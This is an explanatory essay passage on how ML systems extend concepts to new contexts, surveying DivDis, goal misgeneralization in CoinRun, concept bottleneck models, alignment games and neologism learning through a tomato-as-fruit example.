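Armstrong told the AXRP podcast that the right way to extend a concept to a new context depends on the concept. Energy has one clear successor in relativity. The everyday idea of temperature has at least two, the quantity that physicists measure and the feeling of being hot or cold. He doesn't think human values have a true essence that a machine could discover, though he thinks people have often extended them well. His example is the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women.

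The interviewer, Daniel Filan, raised a harder problem. The record of Bitcoin transactions reaches a new length nearly every day. Someone who has always wanted a high bank balance might want a low one once the record reaches a certain length, and nothing in their past behaviour rules this out. Being cautious doesn't help the machine, because the two possible preferences are opposites and no action satisfies both.

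Armstrong replied that a machine should ignore such reversals unless it has evidence for them. Human preferences hardly ever flip for no reason, and most people, if asked, would say they didn't want theirs to. That seems right, but someone has to build this bias into the machine, or the machine has to learn it from people. Armstrong compared the difficulty to the problem of induction.

He also said that critics concentrate too much on how a machine would choose between extensions. In his view, most of the difficulty is in coming up with the right one, and asking a person is only a stopgap. For "fruit", choosing now seems to be the harder part, since current chatbots have learned both meanings but may still choose the wrong one.

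### Heads that disagree

In 2022, getting a classifier to produce more than one candidate rule was still hard. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) presented an algorithm for this called DivDis. Its running example is a classifier trained on photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. An ordinary network learns only one rule from these photographs, usually the simpler one. A single labelled photograph of a cow in a desert would show whether to classify by the animal or the background, but by then the network would have no other rule to switch to.

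DivDis gives one network several outputs, called heads. They share most of the network, but each can learn its own rule. Training uses the labelled photographs together with unlabelled ones from the new setting, where some of the cows are in deserts. The loss is

loss = Σ error(i) + λ₁ Σ MI(i, j) + λ₂ Σ imbalance(i).

The first term is each head's error on the labelled photographs. The second is the mutual information between each pair of heads on the unlabelled ones, which measures how much one head's answers reveal about the other's. The third rises when a head gives one label more often than the researchers expect, so it penalizes a head that labels every photograph "cow". The two λs weight the second and third terms.

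DivDis penalises mutual information between the heads' answers, which is as high when they always give opposite answers as when they always agree. If it rewarded disagreement instead, a head could give the opposite of the other's answer every time while relying on the same features. After training, a person labels a few of the photographs on which the heads differ most, and the algorithm keeps the head that gets the most right.

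Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on bird photographs. In training, every waterbird had water behind it and every landbird had land. They then measured each method's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. DivDis, with two heads and 16 extra labels, got 82 per cent. Two separately trained networks got 35 per cent, and 36 when the researchers used the same procedure to pick the better one. Almost all of the gain therefore came from training the heads to make different predictions. DivDis also reached 90 per cent on tumour images from a hospital that had supplied no labelled data, compared with 87 for the best competing method.

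DivDis did less well on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. When researchers tuned each method using labels for the difficult groups, DivDis got 55 per cent accuracy on its worst group and another method, JTT, got 81. Without those labels, DivDis stayed at 55 while JTT fell to 41.

The method's results also depend on the unlabelled cases. Suppose these are equal numbers of apples, carrots, tomatoes and sticks of rhubarb. The seed rule and the dessert rule then give statistically independent answers, so the penalty is zero for heads that learn them. In a kitchen where 40 per cent of the items are apples, 40 per cent carrots, 10 per cent tomatoes and 10 per cent rhubarb, the two rules agree on 80 per cent of the items, and their mutual information is 0.28 bits. The penalty would then push the heads towards a different pair of rules, possibly ones that no cook or botanist uses.

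### The coin at the end of the level

A program that acts can learn the wrong goal, just as a classifier can learn the wrong meaning for a label. The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts on the far left of a level and must get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin on the far right. The coin is the only source of reward.

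In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels like these and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In training, getting the coin and going to the end had always earned the same reward.

In another of their tests, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then entered mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89 per cent of the time. This is an error only if the trainers cared about the shape, and nothing in the training showed whether they did.

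*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) applied concept extrapolation to the game of the same name, using an algorithm called ACE. The agent first trained on ordinary levels. It then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without reward, and ACE produced two candidate goals that matched "coin" and "end". One version of the agent pursued the average of the two. Another pursued the correct goal, which a person picked after looking at a picture of success under each. The table shows how often each agent got the coin in 50,000 new levels.

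| Agent | Coin collected (%) |
|---|---|
| Moves right, jumping at random | 55.5 |
| Standard training | 59.1 |
| ACE, pursuing both goals | 65.4 |
| ACE, after one human choice | 71.7 |

The first row matters because an agent that runs to the right often hits the coin by accident. The standard agent beat it by only 3.6 points, probably because it was better at avoiding obstacles. One human choice raised the lead to 16.2 points, a large gain for a single bit of information. The agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins, and without a score for an agent trained on the true reward in those levels, we can't tell how many misses were due to the game's difficulty. Aligned AI owns ACE, so outsiders can't easily check how ACE found the two goals.

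More varied training had already solved much of the problem in this game. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the failure. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents that trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to pursue it wherever it was. But the trainers had to know in advance that the coin's position might change, whereas ACE needed only unlabelled experience of the new levels and someone to make the choice.

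The agents in these older experiments were small networks that learned one game from its pictures and rewards. A current agent can be told in words to get the coin, but the general problem remains because instructions leave cases undecided too. *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (Armstrong, August 2026), a plan for a small research team, lists solutions to the problem's main components among the things the team would still have to produce.

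### Naming the attributes first

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built classifiers with an intermediate step that a person can correct. The first part of the classifier predicts attributes that people have named (the "concepts" of the title), such as the colour of a bird's wings. The second part predicts the species from those attributes alone. If the first part mistakes a shadow for a black wing, a person can correct the wing colour and the second part will recalculate the species.

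The researchers could train the two parts separately or together. In joint training, the loss is

loss = error on the final label + λ × total error on the attributes.

The experiment used photographs of 200 bird species with 112 attributes. A second version gave each species its own kind of background during training and a different kind in the test. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers.

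| Model | Ordinary photographs | Changed backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier | 17.5 | 62.7 |
| Bottleneck, parts trained together | 19.9 | 48.2 |
| Bottleneck, parts trained separately | 24.0 | 48.2 |

The bottleneck models were more accurate on new backgrounds, though nearly half their answers were still wrong. They did better because many species share an attribute such as black wings. Black wings therefore appeared against many backgrounds in training, which made the background a poor clue to them.

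Corrections helped more on knee x-rays, where the model graded arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3. Replacing the model's values for two of its ten attributes with a radiologist's readings cut the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. But in one model whose training had put little weight on the attributes, corrections made the grades slightly less accurate.

People rarely have time to check every attribute. *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shen, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) converts the second part of the model into small decision trees. These show which attributes matter most for a particular prediction, and so which a person should check first. In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), the intermediate step is a written caption instead of a fixed list of attributes. Adding one correct attribute to the caption raised accuracy on the most difficult flowers from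 61 to 73 per cent. A user would probably gain less, because the researchers chose the top-ranked attribute of the correct flower, which a user who didn't know the flower couldn't do.

### Information that leaks through

The attributes in a bottleneck model can carry more than their names suggest. Suppose a model scores foods for "has seeds inside", and apples and tomatoes are equally common. The true answer is yes for both, so it gives no information about which food is which. But if the model always scores apples at 0.99 and tomatoes at 0.95, the score identifies the food completely. Researchers call this leakage. In symbols, an attribute's score Ĉ leaks information about the final label Y if

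I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y),

where C is the true attribute and I is mutual information.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that the attribute then no longer fully explains the score, and that changing the score may change more than the attribute. If a person corrects the tomato's score from 0.95 to 1, the second part of the model may classify the tomato as an apple.

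Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage is useful because lists of attributes are nearly always incomplete. A model whose list leaves out scales will struggle to recognise reptiles unless information about scales gets through some other way. The paper proposes training the model to predict well even when a person has filled in every attribute correctly, which should keep corrections working.

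That is a reasonable compromise for reptiles, since their scales are visible in the photograph. But a photograph usually doesn't show whether the cook wants a dessert, so someone would have to add the cook's purpose to the list as a separate attribute and let the user set it.

### Settling a meaning together

In *Alignment Games*, a framework published in September 2026, Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer don't assume that anyone has a complete list at the start. They imagine a client asking for a poster that is "more visually appealing for a five-year-old". The client has bold shapes and less text in mind, while an AI system produces bright colours and cartoons. Both fit the request. If the client replies "make it less childish", the system may change the colours, which were fine, and leave the text as long as before.

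Subramonyam and colleagues propose that the system show its interpretation along with the poster. This interpretation, which they call a frame, includes the attributes that matter, their preferred values, how they depend on each other, what limits apply and which attributes take priority. The client and the system can then identify where their frames differ. They may include different attributes (the system's left out the amount of text), different values for the same attribute, or different priorities. The client can correct the frame directly, add information about the situation, or change how the system reasons about it, for example by saying that the poster is more like a museum display than a birthday invitation.

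The framework came out of earlier research and more than 200 hours of discussion between two of its authors. Their worked examples make the method plausible but don't show that it saves people time. Subramonyam and colleagues don't assume that the frame on the screen matches what happens inside the model. A client might therefore correct the stated interpretation without correcting whatever produced the cartoons.

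In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) describe a way to test such explanations. They add a new word to a language model, train only that word's embedding on examples, and ask the model what the word means. They then put the explanation into a request in place of the word and check whether the answers have the same character as those the word produced.

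According to a summary of the research, *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, researchers taught a model one word using deliberately wrong answers. The model explained that such answers show "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt", which is close enough to be useful. The researchers taught another word using single-sentence answers, and when they asked the small model Gemma 3 for synonyms, one of its suggestions was "lack". They then asked for a "lack answer" to a request for a tiramisu recipe and got a few clipped words. "Lack" produced the terse style better than asking for a single sentence did, although the suggestion had looked like a failure at first. It also partly worked on the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

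So an explanation can pass the test and still mean nothing to a person. The researchers also say they don't yet know under what conditions models can explain what they have learned. But an explanation in plain English could expose a wrong rule early. If a model trained on a household's use of "fruit" explained the word as "plant parts with seeds", a cook could object before the model had classified any tomatoes.

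### The tomato on the counter

These methods need different things, and some of those would be hard to get in an unfamiliar kitchen.

| Method | What it needs | What it could do about the tomato |
|---|---|---|
| DivDis | unlabelled pictures from similar kitchens, and a few labels | find both rules, then keep one for every request |
| Concept bottleneck model | a list of attributes, labelled in training | get it right if the list includes the purpose |
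| Alignment games | a person willing to discuss the request | find out what this person means today |
| New word | examples of the household's usage, and access to the model's embeddings | state the rule it has learned, so that someone can correct it |

DivDis is the least suitable, even with good pictures. If the cook labels one tomato "vegetable", the algorithm discards the head that uses the seed rule, and the robot will give the wrong answer when a child asks for help with botany homework. The robot would do better to keep both heads and choose between them for each request. A bottleneck model with an entry for the purpose of the request could handle both the cook and the child, but only if its designers had anticipated homework questions.

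Conversation is the best fit, because it needs neither a collection of pictures nor a list made in advance. A current vision-language model may be able to choose between the two meanings of "fruit" from the request alone. If the cook wants a fruit salad, the model can leave the tomato out without asking. The fruit bowl is less clear, since some people keep their tomatoes in it, but the model might be able to decide by looking at what is already there.

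The safe choice depends on the task. For a fruit salad, it is safer to treat the tomato as a vegetable. If a guest has an allergy and has asked for a meal without fruit, it is safer to treat the tomato as a fruit until someone has asked the guest. In both cases the robot should ask whether to use the tomato, a question a person can answer without deciding whether it is a fruit.
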